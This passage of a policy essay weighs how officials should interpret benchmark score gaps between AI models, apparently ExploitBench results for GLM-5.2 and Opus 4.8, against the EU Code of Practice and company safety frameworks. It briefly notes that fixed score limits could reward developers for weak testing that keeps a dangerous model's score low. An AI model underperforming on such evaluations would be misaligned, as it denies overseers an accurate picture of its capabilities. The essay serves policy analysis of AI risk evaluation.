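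The Act defines the abilities that create systemic risk as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. This is a relative standard, so Remler's objection to rankings applies to it. A model could stop meeting the definition because other models had improved, even if it remained as dangerous as before.

Score gaps have a more direct role in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it set their own risk tiers and decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable. They can do less work for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This is a sensible first check, unless both models score so high, such as 99%, that the benchmark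 can't separate them. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the company know of no other difference likely to increase the risk.

AI companies' safety frameworks usually describe their thresholds in words. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff begin with automated tests that are easy to repeat. High scores can lead to closer study, such as expert testing or trials with people. An internal group then advises on whether the model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards.

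Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview also depended on a description of what the model could do. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and combine these into complete attacks. Such a description is closer to the feared harm than a percentage is, but it leaves more room for judgement, and the company making that judgement also profits from releasing the model. The Belfer Center considers companies' frameworks for these decisions useful but objects that they are voluntary, differ between companies and may weaken under competition.

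OpenAI's framework also takes marginal risk into account. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This reasoning is fair for a single decision, but if every company followed it, one careless release could lower safeguards across the industry.

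### Should officials act on a score alone?

Better evidence often arrives too late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. In 72 hours, officials could run automated benchmarks and perhaps a simulated attack, but not a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

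Acting early can also be worthwhile when the danger is unlikely. A precaution pays for itself if

q × e × L > c

Here q is the chance that the model would cause a serious harm, L is the cost of that harm, e is the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent, and c is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a short delay costs $5 million and would entirely prevent a $500 million harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%. A benchmark score can justify the delay by raising a reasonable estimate of that chance above 1%, even if it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

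The same formula also shows when a precaution is poor. If the delay would prevent only a fifth of the harm, the chance of harm would have to exceed 5% to justify it. Restricting a closed model may prevent very little if attackers can download one that is nearly as good. It may also seriously hinder defenders, who use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that even GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

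No one can calculate q from a score. For example, experts had expected epidemic risk to rise once a model matched top virologists on the virology test, but forecasts made after one did so did not show that rise. An automatic ban at that score would have covered many ordinary models because of a forecast that experts no longer appeared to hold. Fixed score limits would also reward developers for testing their models badly, since a weak prompt or a small computing budget could keep a dangerous model's score under the limit.

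The case for acting on a score alone is therefore strongest for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as a two-week delay, access limited to vetted users or an urgent round of further tests. Officials should set an end date for the measure and say which result would lift or extend it. A permanent ban needs evidence that the model adds harm and that the ban would keep the ability away from attackers. Open-weight releases justify a lower bar for delay because they can't be reversed, although American officials have little power to delay a Chinese one. In an August 2026 commentary for CNAS, Remler rejected both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and called for stronger evidence along with direct action against China's AI developers.

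### What to report beside a gap

A policymaker who reads that Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 16.7 points on ExploitBench needs several other facts to interpret the number. CAISI's assessment supplies most of them:

| What to state | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench |
|---|---|
| Scores and uncertainty | 21.4% and 38.1%, each with a standard error of about one point |
| What the score counts | achievements on 41 flaws in one program, with partial credit |
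| Complete successes | the number of flaws each model exploited fully, which the averages don't reveal |
| Room for improvement | Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, so neither model was near the maximum |
| Test conditions | up to 300 messages per task, with Opus's system-level safeguards off |
| Access | GLM-5.2's weights are public; the public version of Opus has its safeguards on |
| Baseline | the best earlier open-weight model, although DeepSeek V4 Pro has no score on this test |
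| Not tested | people using the models, and networks with active defenders |

The report should also name the decision the gap is meant to inform and the part of expected harm it relates to. If someone has estimated the added harm, the report should give policymakers the whole range and the assumptions behind it. If nobody has, the report should say so. For this pair, it might read: "GLM-5.2 doesn't get as far as Opus 4.8 in building exploits, but anyone can run it without safeguards. We don't know how many more attacks would succeed because of it. Testing it and the best earlier open model against defended networks would help us find out."
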